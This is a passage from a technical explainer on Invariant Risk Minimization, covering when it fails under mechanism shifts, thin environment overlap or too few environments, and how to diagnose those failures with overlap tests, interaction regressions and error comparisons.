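More recent theory extends the case for IRM to nonlinear models but does not remove this limitation. In *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Toyota and Fukumizu (2024) prove that the exact IRM solution, as opposed to the IRMv1 solution, minimises the out-of-distribution risk for continuous representations in both regression and classification. They assume that the whole distribution of the label given the invariant features stays fixed, while the rest of the data can vary freely.

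Some mechanism shifts satisfy this assumption. With unit variances and independent causes, the label given $x_1$ has mean $x_1$ and variance 2 whether $c$ is 1 or $-1$, so the theorem allows $c$ to change sign. It does not cover a change in $c$ from 1 to 3, which raises the variance to 10. It also does not cover the variation in $\sigma^2$ that exposed $x_3$ in the three-feature model, because that variation changes the variance of the label given $x_1$. Varying the noise in $x_3$ across environments instead would expose $x_3$ without violating the assumption.

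Toyota and Fukumizu also assume that every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments. The predictor that gave each contested word half its weight shows how this can fail, since it was invariant across the two training forums but not across forums in general. They note that nobody has yet found conditions on the training environments that guarantee the assumption holds in their general setting.

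*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), which criticises the method, assumes that even more stays fixed. In its model, the invariant features and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, and only the other features change. It defines the optimal invariant predictor as the one with the lowest worst-case risk when those other features shift arbitrarily. Supporters and critics of IRM have thus mostly argued about whether the method finds the invariant features, in models where a predictor should rely on them. Choraria and colleagues present their work as the first to characterise IRM under explicit changes in the mechanism.

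If the invariant cause is not always best in the worst case, an alternative is to minimise the largest training error directly. For $c = 1$ or $c = 3$ and the two causes alone, this gives $x_1 + 2\,x_2$, the correct answer. Arjovsky and colleagues considered and rejected this approach, known as robust learning. They show that, under regularity conditions, its solution is a stationary point of a weighted average of the training errors, so it is as prone as ERM to using spurious features. With $x_3$ available, the best linear predictor by this criterion is $\tfrac{1}{3}(x_1 + 2\,x_2) + \tfrac{2}{3}x_3$, which has an error of 0.67 in both training environments and fails when $x_3$ changes. Robust learning keeps both the varying cause $x_2$ and the effect $x_3$, while IRM, given enough variation, drops both. Keeping $x_2$ and dropping $x_3$ requires information that neither objective contains,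 such as which features are causes or which environments share a mechanism.

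## What IRM learns when environments share few inputs

When training environments have little overlap in support, the IRM constraint is too weak. The constraint compares environments only at feature values that occur in more than one of them, so if few values do, a spurious feature can satisfy it. This differs from a mechanism shift, which makes the constraint so strict that IRM drops causes needed for good prediction.

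### An empty constraint

Suppose a label $y$ has one cause, $x_1$, and a background feature $b$ picks up the noise in the label, but in opposite directions in two environments:

$$y \leftarrow x_1 + u, \qquad b \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2} + (y - x_1) \ \text{ or } \ b \leftarrow \tfrac{5}{2} - (y - x_1)$$

The noise $u$ is uniform between $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and independent of $x_1$. So $b$ lies in $[0,1]$ in environment 1 and in $[2,3]$ in environment 2. A high $b$ goes with a high label in environment 1 and with a low label in environment 2, which is the kind of unstable relation that IRM should remove. With an unrestricted classifier, it does not:

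1. Let the representation be the whole input $(x_1, b)$. The best prediction is $x_1 + b - \tfrac{1}{2}$ in environment 1 and $x_1 + \tfrac{5}{2} - b$ in environment 2. Both have zero error.
2. A single classifier can contain both rules. It applies one when $b$ is below 1.5 and the other when $b$ is above.
3. This classifier is optimal in each environment, so the full input satisfies the constraint.
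4. Predicting with $x_1$ alone has an error of $1/12$, or about 0.083. IRM takes the solution with the lowest loss, so it keeps $b$.

If $b$ were in $[0,1]$ in both environments and the slopes were still opposite, the same input would need a different prediction in each environment. No classifier could give both, so IRM would return $x_1$.

The argument holds for any environments whose inputs don't overlap, provided the model is flexible enough to learn a separate rule for each. The best predictor on the pooled data is then the best in every environment, so IRM and ERM have the same solution. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't change this solution, because its IRMv1 penalty is already zero. In the example, the solution stops predicting well once an intervention changes $b$. Fixing $b$ at 10 raises its error from zero to about 56, while the error of $x_1$ stays at 0.083. The optimality theorem of Toyota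 and Fukumizu therefore doesn't apply to the example, because it assumes that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments.

In the forums, anything that reveals where a comment was posted, such as a local abbreviation, could serve the same role as $b$'s location. IRM would then keep using the slur's meaning in each forum, which helps there, but it would also keep using the angry replies. Neither rule would have any support in a third forum.

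A linear predictor is less likely to rely on $b$. If the prediction must have the form $a_0 + a_1x_1 + a_2b$, the coefficient on $b$ would have to be 1 in environment 1 and $-1$ in environment 2. The same coefficients must apply in both environments, so IRM returns $x_1$ even though the environments share no value of $b$. But this protection requires the *whole* predictor to be linear. IRMv1 restricts only the multiplier $w$, so a neural network $\Phi$ can compute the two-part rule and output the prediction directly.

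Assuming linearity can also hide an invariant relation. Suppose $y = x^2$ plus noise, where $x$ is a stable cause of $y$ and is uniform on $[0,1]$ in one environment and on $[2,3]$ in the other. The best straight line has a slope of 1 in the first environment and 5 in the second, so a linear method would misclassify the fixed mechanism as one that shifts. When environments share no inputs, the relations that count as invariant depend on the choice of model, and we cannot use the data to correct that choice.

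A small overlap between environments may not stop IRM from relying on $b$. Suppose $b$ in environment 2 is $1.4 - (y - x_1)$, so that it lies in $[0.9, 1.9]$ and shares a tenth of its range with environment 1. A representation can replace all values of $b$ in the shared range with a single marker and keep the exact value elsewhere. Given $x_1$ and the marker, the expected label is $x_1 + 0.45$ in both environments, so the constraint holds exactly. The training error is about 0.00008, a thousandth of the error from using $x_1$ alone, so IRM still relies on $b$.

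### Values that no training environment contains

The training environments can overlap completely and still leave a gap between themselves and future environments. In their 2021 paper on the information bottleneck, Ahuja and colleagues work out which gaps matter. Their model of classification is

$$Y^e \leftarrow I(w^*_{inv} \cdot Z^e_{inv}) \oplus N^e, \qquad X^e \leftarrow S(Z^e_{inv}, Z^e_{spu})$$

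The input $X$ is an invertible linear mixture of the invariant features $Z_{inv}$ and the spurious features $Z_{spu}$. The function $I$ is 1 if its argument is nonnegative and 0 otherwise. The noise $N^e$ flips the label ($\oplus$) with probability $q$ below one half. The vector $w^*_{inv}$, which defines the boundary between the classes, is the same in every environment, so there is no mechanism shift.

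Ahuja and colleagues call the invariant features *fully informative* if they are sufficient in every environment, as they are in this model, and *partially informative* if they are insufficient in at least one. They consider the invariant features fully informative in most datasets with human labels, because annotators label the animal in a picture and ignore the background. A blurred picture is an exception, since an annotator may guess the animal from its surroundings.

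Their impossibility theorem concerns new values of the *invariant* features. It assumes that these features are bounded in training and that a gap separates the two classes. The proof uses the fact that the true boundary can be tilted without misclassifying any training point. For example, if every training point lies at least 1 unit from the boundary and at most 10 units from the origin, rotating the boundary about the origin by up to five degrees moves no training point to the other side. Infinitely many boundaries could therefore have produced exactly the same data, but an algorithm can return only one. A test environment may put all its probability in the region where the returned boundary and the true one give different labels, and the error there is $1 - q$ instead of $q$.

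The same argument applies to partially informative features, and adding environments does not help if the gap remains. The theorem rules out a guarantee of success, but a classifier can still succeed in a particular environment. For example, a classifier with a slightly wrong boundary will do well on a new forum that has few comments near that boundary.

Linear regression avoids this problem because the label's numerical value determines the slope, not just which side of a boundary a point lies on. Arjovsky and colleagues' guarantee requires the training environments to differ, but Ahuja and colleagues show that this condition restricts only averages of products of the features and the noise. Bounded features can satisfy it, so the training data may come from a small region while test environments lie anywhere.

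### Spurious features that fit in the gap

Now suppose that every value of the invariant features does occur in training. Ahuja and colleagues illustrate what can still go wrong with two binary features. The shape of the animal, $x_{inv}$, equals the label, and the background, $x_{spu}$, agrees with the shape with a probability $p^e$ that varies between environments. Consider the rule

$$\text{predict 1 if } \ x_{inv} + 0.5\,x_{spu} \ge 0.75$$

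The rule is correct for all four combinations of shape and background, so it has zero error in every training environment and satisfies the IRM constraint. The same is true of any rule of this kind that gives the shape more weight than the background. The environments overlap fully here, and the correct prediction for each input is the same in all of them, so IRM does not favour the rule that ignores the background, even with infinitely many environments of this kind.

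The rule remains correct in test environments where the background is 0 or 1. In a new environment where the background is 2, an animal with $x_{inv} = 0$ gets a score of 1, and the rule gives the wrong label.

The general theorem follows the same logic. When there is a gap between the classes, a classifier can put a small weight on bounded spurious features without changing any label it predicts in training. ERM and IRM therefore both have solutions that use spurious features. All their solutions generalise if every combination of invariant and spurious features that can occur at test time also occurs in training, but they may not if the spurious features can take new values.

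The condition on combinations can fail even when every feature value appears in training. For example, if all the cows in training stand on grass and all the camels on sand, a classifier that uses only the background has no training error but misclassifies a cow on a beach.

### The information bottleneck

Ahuja and colleagues' remedy is to prefer predictors that retain less information. Among the predictors with low enough error, the *information bottleneck* selects the one whose output has the lowest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a variable is. In the example with $p^e = 0.9$, shape and background together have an entropy of 1.47 bits, and either one alone has 1 bit. The background alone mislabels 10% of the animals, so shape alone is the lowest-entropy representation that makes no errors.

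The proof for the general case assumes that the spurious features in training are a linear function of the invariant ones plus independent noise. Any weight on the spurious features adds this noise to the classifier's score. Removing the noise lowers the entropy and leaves every training label correct, so the solution with the lowest entropy gives the spurious features no weight.

Adding the bottleneck to ERM gives IB-ERM, and adding it to IRM gives IB-IRM. The bottleneck cannot replace the invariance constraint when the invariant features are only partially informative. Suppose the label depends on two invariant bits, with some noise, while a single spurious bit predicts the label more accurately than they do. The spurious bit has both lower entropy and lower error, so IB-ERM would select it. The IRM constraint excludes it if its accuracy varies between environments.

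The table lists which of the four methods have a guarantee under the paper's assumptions. For partially informative features, the guarantees also hold only if there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently.

| Task | Invariant features at test | Spurious features at test | Guarantee if fully informative | Guarantee if partially informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classification | new values possible | any | none | none |
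| Linear classification | values seen in training | new values possible | IB-ERM, IB-IRM | IB-IRM |
| Linear classification | values seen in training | combinations seen in training | all four | IRM, IB-IRM |
| Linear regression | new values possible | new values possible | all four | IRM, IB-IRM |

IB-IRM has a guarantee in every case where one is possible, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend it to users who don't know whether their invariant features are fully informative. Their experiments support this recommendation only in part. In a synthetic version of the cows and camels problem with three training environments, ERM had a classification error of 0.42 and IRM 0.45, while IB-ERM and IB-IRM both had errors of 0.00. With six environments, IB-ERM's error was 0.02, but IB-IRM's rose to 0.43. On photographs with artificially coloured backgrounds, accuracy was 31.7% for IB-ERM, 25.1% for IB-IRM,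 22.7% for ERM and 18.5% for IRM. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM there.

Accuracy also depends on which data is used to tune the penalty weights. On the Colored MNIST version with noisy labels, IRM reached 67.0% and IB-IRM 67.7% when the weights were tuned on samples from the *test* environment. When they were tuned only on training environments, all four methods stayed below 20%. A user who has no data from the new environment can't count on the higher figures.

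### Overlap that a dataset barely contains

The theorems above treat a value as covered if it has any positive probability in training, however small. In a ten-class Colored MNIST experiment by Ahuja and colleagues, many combinations of digit and colour are covered in this sense but rare in training. Each digit has its own colour. One training environment always uses that colour, and the other replaces it with a random colour in 10% of the images. At test time all colours are random.

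If the random colours come from the same ten, every combination of digit and colour occurs in training. Linear theory would then predict that ERM succeeds with unlimited data, but only about 1,800 of the 40,000 training images have a mismatched colour, or roughly 20 for each mismatched combination. ERM reached an accuracy of 60.3% and IRM 61.5%. Adding the bottleneck to ERM (IB-ERM) raised its accuracy to 71.8%, still far below the 99.0% of a model trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the digit.

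Continuous features can make the shared region even thinner. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so two environments with normally distributed features always technically overlap. But if their means are ten standard deviations apart, fewer than one point in three million lies closer to the other environment's mean than to its own. The exact IRM constraint applies at every such point, but a dataset of ordinary size contains none.

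*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* turns this into a theorem about nonlinear models. Each class in each environment has a centre in a space of $d_e$ non-invariant features, and the points scatter around it with unit variance in every direction. The input can be any function of the invariant and non-invariant features from which both are recoverable. The proof constructs a deceptive predictor:

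1. Draw a ball around every class centre in the training environments, large enough to contain nearly all of its points.
2. Inside the balls, use only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, use all the features, with the weights that ERM would choose.

With balls of radius $\sqrt{2d_e}$, the share of training points outside the balls is at most $e^{-d_e/8}$. For 100 non-invariant features, that is under four in a million, so a training set of 60,000 points would probably contain none. In that case, the deceptive predictor matches the optimal invariant one on every training point. The gradient penalty is also tiny, because it shrinks with the square of the share of points outside the balls.

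The difference appears in a new environment. In 100 dimensions, a point typically lies 10 units from its own class centre. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the new class centres lie at least 19.2 units from every old one. By the same argument with balls, fewer than one test point in 100,000 falls inside any of the balls around the old centres, and the predictor behaves like ERM on all other test points. By the theorem, if the non-invariant features are also similar enough across the training environments, and their link to the label reverses strongly enough at test time, the predictor's error rate approaches or exceeds 97.5%.

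This proves that the deceptive predictor exists, but not that training finds it. The paper argues that IRM's penalised objective will often be lower for the deceptive predictor than for the invariant one, since the deceptive predictor has a lower loss outside the balls and almost no penalty. The objective differs only slightly between the two because so few points lie outside the balls. A network's predictions in a distant environment then depend on how it extrapolates, which the IRM objective does not control.

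The paper concludes that if the training environments were varied enough to prevent this, ERM should do just as well. That conclusion requires training to cover the possible environments, not just the possible inputs. In the noisy Colored MNIST, where IRM clearly beat ERM, the test set has no new digits or colours, but the correlation between colour and label is reversed. IRM is most likely to help when the test inputs are similar to those seen in training but the correlations have changed.

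### Labels tied to the environment

On some datasets, a model can predict well by identifying which environment an input came from. If 90% of the comments in one forum are toxic and 10% in the other, a classifier that predicts toxicity from the forum alone is right 90% of the time. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a representation can satisfy the IRM constraint because none of its values occur in more than one environment. In the extreme case where the label equals the environment, this representation is an exact IRM solution.

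To test the idea, Guo and colleagues built a version of Colored MNIST with three colours. Label 1 makes up 90% of environment 1 and 10% of environment 2. With probability $\rho$, a digit with label 1 is green in environment 1 and blue in environment 2, and a digit with label 0 is red in both. Otherwise the digit has one of the other two colours. In the test environment, the labels are balanced and red's association with the labels is reversed, with 80% of the digits with label 1 coloured red.

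The proposed fix adds a term that makes the features of each class similar across environments. One version penalises the distance between the two feature distributions. The other trains a second network to predict the environment from the features and penalises the model when that network succeeds. Either penalty discourages a representation that encodes the environment. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the last column is for a model trained and tested on greyscale images.

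| $\rho$ | ERM | IRM | IRM with distance term | IRM with guessing network | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 30.2 | 58.0 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 73.1 |
| 0.85 | 27.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 | 63.9 | 73.5 |
| 0.90 | 24.6 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 49.3 | 73.6 |

IRM performs worse as colour becomes more informative, but still much better than ERM. The fix recovers much of the lost performance at 0.80 and none at 0.90.

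It is less clear that missing overlap causes the decline. The environments do overlap, though thinly. All three colours occur in both, so colour never identifies the environment with certainty. At $\rho = 0.9$, over 99% of the green digits in environment 1 have label 1, compared with 10% in environment 2. The exact constraint would detect this contradiction. But only 5% of the images in environment 2 are green, so the contradiction may have little influence on training.

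The digit's shape isn't an invariant feature in this dataset either. Guo and colleagues flip 25% of the labels and describe the link between shape and label as fixed. If it were fixed, the share of label 1 in any environment would have to lie between 25% and 75%. The dataset's shares of 90% and 10% are possible only if the link differs between environments. Some of IRM's loss may therefore come from a constraint that is too strict about shape, not only too weak about colour.

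Guo and colleagues also tried balancing the two labels within each environment, which removes the advantage of recognising the environment. Accuracy did not improve, because in their design red is equally common among digits with a given label in both training environments. Once the labels are balanced, "red or not red" is an exactly invariant feature, and at $\rho = 0.9$ it predicts the label with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape. IRM should therefore select it under its own criterion. Preventing this would require a training environment in which red has a different relationship to the label, and more overlap between the existing two would not help.

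The added matching term cannot remove this feature, because the feature's distribution within each class is already the same in both environments. Without IRM, the matching methods reached only 23% to 30% accuracy, not far above the 20% that a classifier based on red alone would achieve. The term would also fail to remove the background feature $b$ from the start of this section, because the two-part rule described there outputs the label itself, and for a given label that output is the same in every environment.

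Matching can also discard useful features. Arjovsky and colleagues object to methods that give the features the same distribution in every environment, because the distribution of a genuine cause may change between environments. Matching within each class is milder but has a similar weakness. If the toxic comments in one forum are mostly insults and those in the other are mostly threats, matching within the toxic class pushes the model to ignore the difference between insults and threats, even if each is judged the same way in both forums.

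## Checking which assumption fails

A mechanism shift makes IRM drop useful causes, while poor overlap lets it keep spurious features. Either can make the model do badly on a new forum, so the error there isn't enough to tell which one is responsible, but the training data can usually narrow it down. It is best to check overlap first, because a test for a mechanism shift has power only where the environments share inputs.

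### Measuring overlap

A user can measure overlap by training a classifier to predict which environment an input came from. For two samples, *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) labels the points of one sample 0 and those of the other 1, shuffles them, trains on one part and measures accuracy on the rest. If both samples have the same distribution, the accuracy should be near one half, with a variance of about $1/(4n)$ for $n$ held-out points, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). With 1,000 held-out comments, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy of 54% is good evidence that two forums differ. For small samples, a user can shuffle the environment labels many times and compare the resulting accuracies with the original one. This requires retraining the classifier after every shuffle, according to *Classification accuracy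 as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016).

But IRM needs environments that differ, since identical ones expose no spurious features. The question is whether they share inputs, and the classifier's individual scores answer it better than its accuracy. Let $s(x)$ be the estimated probability that input $x$ came from environment 1. With equal amounts of data from both environments,

$$\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} = \frac{s(x)}{1 - s(x)}$$

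where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the densities of the inputs. A score of 0.9 means that the input is nine times as common in environment 1. Suppose a word appears in 90% of the comments in one forum and 10% in the other. A classifier that sees only this word has an accuracy of 90%, yet all its scores are 0.1 or 0.9, and both forums contain many comments with and without the word. Overlap fails when the scores pile up near 0 and 1.

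Causal inference has the same problem with treated and untreated groups. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines *strict overlap* as the condition that every score lies between $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ for some fixed $\eta > 0$. This is hard to satisfy with many features, because small differences add up. Suppose the features are independent and normally distributed with unit variance, and each mean differs by 0.2 between two environments. The best possible classifier then gives:

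| Number of features | Accuracy | Share of inputs with scores from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 100% |
| 25 | 69% | 95% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

*Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017) shows that, in several cases, strict overlap forces the average difference in means towards zero as the number of features grows.

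Near-perfect accuracy in predicting the environment from raw text or images is normal and no reason to give up on IRM. The next step is to train the same kind of classifier on the learned representation. Moderate predicted probabilities mean that the environments overlap there, so IRM can be used to compare them. If the probabilities are still near 0 and 1, the network may have learned a separate rule for each environment.

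It is best to do this at several layers of the network, not only at its output. In the earlier example with the background feature $b$, the two-part rule outputs the label, so a classifier trained on that output would indicate complete overlap, even though the network must have used $b$ to compute the label.

The scores can be wrong. A weak classifier may miss a difference, and an overconfident one may give scores of 0.99 to inputs that both environments share. If the scores are accurate, about 90% of held-out inputs with scores near 0.9 should come from environment 1. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) turns this kind of comparison into a formal test. The method draws artificial labels from the classifier's probabilities, trains a second model to distinguish them from the real labels, and tests whether the discrepancy exceeds a chosen tolerance.

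### Testing the mechanism in the shared region

The next step is to keep only the inputs with moderate scores and test whether the label depends on its causes in the same way in each environment. The scores should come from the candidate causes alone, because selecting on a function of the causes leaves the expected label given those causes unchanged. Selecting on an effect of the label, such as angry replies, can distort that expectation.

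The simplest test is a regression with interaction terms:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta^\top x + d\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma^\top x) + \epsilon$$

Here $d$ is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, so $\gamma$ measures how much each cause's effect differs between them. If the slur's effect is 1 in one forum and $-1$ in the other, its interaction coefficient has absolute value 2. With 1,000 comments per forum and complete overlap, sampling error could not explain a difference of that size.

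If this regression includes a feature caused by the label, the coefficients can differ between environments even when the causal mechanism is the same. In the two-feature example of Arjovsky and colleagues, the causal effect of $X_1$ is the same in both environments, but its coefficient differs once the regression includes $X_2$. The interaction test therefore detects mechanism shifts only if the user knows or assumes which features are causes.

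Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, requires less prior knowledge. It fits a pooled regression for each set of candidate features and tests whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. It then returns the features common to all sets that pass. According to the talk on *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, the approach works well when the features are fully observed. It is harder to apply to images or text, where the causes are not given as separate features.

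A common shortcut is to compare only the mean and variance of the residuals across environments, but this test can wrongly accept or reject a candidate cause. When the slur's effect is 1 in one forum and $-1$ in the other, the pooled residuals have mean zero and variance 2 in both forums, so the test accepts the slur even though its effects are opposite. In the two-feature example, the residuals from the true cause have variances of 10 and 20, so the test rejects $X_1$ even though its mechanism is fixed in IRM's sense. Plotting the residuals against each candidate cause, separately by environment, avoids both errors. For the slur, the plot would show a slope of 1 in one forum and $-1$ in the other.

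Tests without a linear model also exist. *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test Using Conformal Prediction and Weighted Rank Sum* (2020) points out that the distribution of the label given the input is the same in two environments exactly when the label and the environment are independent given the input. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tests this with a classifier $h$ that predicts the environment from the input *and* the label. Its statistic is a weighted accuracy,

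$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P_1(h = 1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_2\big[r(X)\,\mathbf{1}\{h = 2\}\big], \qquad r(x) = \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$$

The weights $r$ make the inputs from environment 2 resemble those from environment 1. If the label depends on the input in the same way in both, the second term equals $\tfrac{1}{2}P_1(h=2)$ and the total is one half for any classifier. A total clearly different from one half therefore indicates that the label depends on the input differently in the two environments. *Distance and Kernel-Based Measures for Global and Local Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Testing* (2022) also offers local tests, which could help find the comments that two forums judge differently.

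These tests compare whole distributions, whereas IRM only requires the expected label to be stable. If one forum's moderators were more careless than another's, the tests would reject even though the mechanism had not shifted. A rejection is therefore a reason to recheck the interaction terms or the residual plots.

### When the test finds no difference

When the environments overlap little, a null result from this test is weak evidence that the mechanism is fixed, because the shared region contains few points and they lie close together.

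If a cause is uniform on $[0, 1]$ in both forums, with 1,000 comments in each and unit noise, the standard error of the difference in slopes is 0.15. The interaction test then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43. If the cause is instead uniform on $[0.9, 1.9]$ in the second forum, the forums share a tenth of their range. Each has about 100 comments in the shared range, and the cause's spread there is a tenth as large. The standard error from those comments is 4.9, so the difference would have to be about 14 for the test to have the same chance of detecting it. Matching the original precision would take a thousand times as much data.

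The average label in the shared strip has a standard error of about 0.14, which is still small enough to reveal a difference in level between the forums. But that difference may only mean that one forum's moderators are stricter about everything.

Fitting the regression to all the data would reduce the standard error, but the result would then depend on assuming linearity, which was misleading in the earlier example with $y = x^2$.

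Weighting doesn't solve the problem either. *Covariate Shift Corrected Conditional Randomization Test* (2024) warns that very high density ratios increase the variance of a weighted test and can reduce its power, though it offers a method to limit these effects. In the table of normally distributed features, weighting 1,000 inputs leaves the equivalent of about 18 with 100 features and less than one with 400. Unlabelled data can improve the estimated weights, as *A Two-Sample Conditional Distribution Test* suggests, but cannot supply labels in a region where one forum has no comments.

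Reporting a confidence interval for $\gamma$ is therefore better than reporting "no difference". An interval from $-0.1$ to $0.1$ supports a shared mechanism, while one from $-10$ to $10$ shows only that the forums were not comparable.

### Comparing errors by environment

If the mechanism test is inconclusive, or if nobody knows which features are causes, the prediction errors of different models are the next source of evidence. Train a pooled ERM model, a separate model for each environment, and IRM with a range of penalty weights $\lambda$. Then compare their errors on held-out data from each environment. Three examples from earlier give distinct patterns, with unlimited data and exact IRM solutions:

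| Situation | Pooled ERM | Separate models | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause changes sign, no effects available | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| A spurious feature, with overlap | 0.92 and 0.96 | 0.91 and 0.95 | 10 and 20 |
| A spurious feature $b$, no overlap, flexible model | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the separate models do much better than the pooled one, this suggests that the same input needs different predictions in different environments. If the separate models only match the pooled one while IRM does much worse, IRM has probably discarded a feature that helps prediction in every training environment. That feature may be an effect of the label, which is the kind of feature IRM is meant to remove. If all the models agree, the IRM constraint has changed nothing, either because there was nothing to remove or because the environments don't overlap.

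Each separate model is fitted to less data, which can hide its advantage over a pooled model. With 100 features, unit noise and 1,000 comments per forum, fitting the coefficients adds about 0.11 to a separate model's squared error and about 0.05 to that of a model pooled over two forums, so an advantage smaller than about 0.06 would not show up.

None of these errors shows whether a spurious feature will cause harm in a new environment. Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, gives an example with two binary features. The invariant one agrees with the label 77.5% of the time in every environment, and the spurious one agrees 90% of the time on average in training. Logistic regression then predicts from the spurious feature alone. In a new environment where that feature agrees 85% of the time, the model has an error of 15%, while the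 invariant feature would give 22.5%. Where the spurious feature agrees only 35% of the time, the same model has an error of 65%. The training data are identical in both cases. In practice, one can leave out each environment in turn, train on the others and test on the one left out, but this reveals only the kinds of change that the available environments contain.

The errors on the left-out environment also help show what the penalty does as $\lambda$ rises. If they fall while the training errors increase, the penalty is removing a feature that doesn't transfer. If both increase, IRM may be discarding a cause, or the optimisation may have failed.

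### A penalty near zero

Users may be tempted to skip all this and look at the IRMv1 penalty, which is zero when the constraint holds. However, a low training loss forces the penalty to be small whatever features the model uses, as Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the total training loss is at most $\delta$, then in each environment

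$$\left|\nabla_w R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\right|^2 \le 2L\delta$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change with $w$. For the squared error, $L$ is twice the mean square of $\Phi$. A model with a total loss of 0.01 on labels with a mean square of 1 therefore has a penalty of at most about 0.05 in each environment. A network large enough to fit every training label exactly has a penalty of zero, including one that has merely memorised the data.

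A stronger check applies the definition of invariance directly. It groups held-out inputs by the model's prediction and compares each group's average label across environments. If comments with a predicted toxicity of 0.3 have an average label of 0.4 in one forum and 0.5 in another, the prediction is not invariant, regardless of the penalty. This comparison also requires the environments to overlap, but only in the model's predictions.

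### Too few environments

IRM can also keep spurious features when the environments overlap completely and the mechanism is fixed. Suppose toxic comments attract both angry replies and reports to the moderators. With labels $y = \pm 1$, let these two features have means $(2y, y)$ in one forum and $(y, 2y)$ in the other, with independent unit-variance noise. Each feature's relation to the label changes between forums, but their sum has mean $3y$ and variance 2 in both. The best classifier based on the sum is therefore the same in both forums, and it predicts the label with 98% accuracy, so IRM can keep the sum. A third forum with means $(y, 0)$ would show that the sum is spurious, because its mean there would be $y$ instead of $3y$.

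*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves the general version for linear models. If there are $d_e$ spurious features and at most $d_e$ environments, with linearly independent means, some combination of the spurious features satisfies the constraint. Adding this combination to the invariant features lowers the training error, so the IRM solution includes it. With more than $d_e$ environments, and barring coincidences in their means and variances, every nonzero solution gives the spurious features zero weight.

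The paper tests this on simulated data with three invariant and six spurious features. The invariant features allow 71.9% accuracy, and the spurious ones allow 99.8% as long as their relation to the label stays the same. With up to six training environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM, and both failed when the spurious features' relation to the label was reversed in the test data. With more than six, IRM came close to the optimal invariant predictor. In some runs six were enough, perhaps because the spurious solution is then a single point that the optimiser can fail to find.

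The agreement with the theorem depended on tuning, because training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless $\lambda$ and the learning rate were chosen carefully. A user who sees IRM match ERM should therefore vary these settings before concluding that there are too few environments. Training repeatedly with a different environment left out also helps. If the model uses different features each time, the environments probably don't determine the solution. Nobody knows how many spurious features real text or images contain, but a project with two forums should assume that there are more than two such features.

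### Failures of the method itself

Some failures come from IRMv1's approximation of IRM, not from the data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath et al., 2021) shows this with a label and two features that each equal $1$ or $-1$. Feature $x_1$ disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment, while $x_2$ disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Full IRM returns the predictor $0.8\,x_1$.

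For a predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the IRMv1 gradient is zero in an environment when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 1.6\,t\,w_1w_2 = 0.8\,w_1 + t\,w_2$$

where $t$ is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $1.6\,w_1w_2 = w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 0.625$. The first option gives $0.8\,x_1$ or zero. The second gives $0.625\,x_1 \pm 0.331\,x_2$, and the version with the plus sign has the lowest training loss of all four solutions.

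That predictor relies on $x_2$ even more than ERM, which gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.25. In a new environment where $x_2$ disagrees with the label 90% of the time, half the mean squared error is 0.18 for full IRM, about 0.3 for ERM and 0.38 for linear IRM. Raising $\lambda$ increases the error in this case.

Comparing the average label at each predicted value across environments reveals the problem. When $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, the model predicts 0.29 in both environments, but the average label is 0.38 in one and 0.50 in the other. The gradient is zero only because these errors cancel against errors at other predictions. The extra solutions exist only if $x_1$ disagrees with the label less than about 14.6% of the time. In the standard Colored MNIST, the digit disagrees with the label 25% of the time, so the extra solutions do not arise there, and a method can succeed on that test and still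 have this flaw.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) gives a regression example with the same four-solution pattern. In that example, the solution IRMv1 reached depended heavily on the starting point, and most starting points did not lead to the invariant solution. Training from several starting points is therefore an easy way to check for this problem.

Another failure is collapse to a constant prediction, which Kamath and colleagues observed when the environments were slightly noisy. If the error rate of $x_1$ differs slightly between three or more environments, each environment gives a different equation for the two coefficients, and usually all the equations hold only when both coefficients are zero. In the experiments of *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, IRMv1 with the usual penalty had a loss of 0.69 in both training and testing on all three classification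 tasks, the same as a classifier that always gives both labels a probability of one half. On one of those tasks, a predictor restricted to the invariant features had a loss of 0.47, and IRMv1 with a different optimisation method reached 0.51 in testing. A loss equal to that of a constant prediction therefore does not prove that the invariant features are uninformative.

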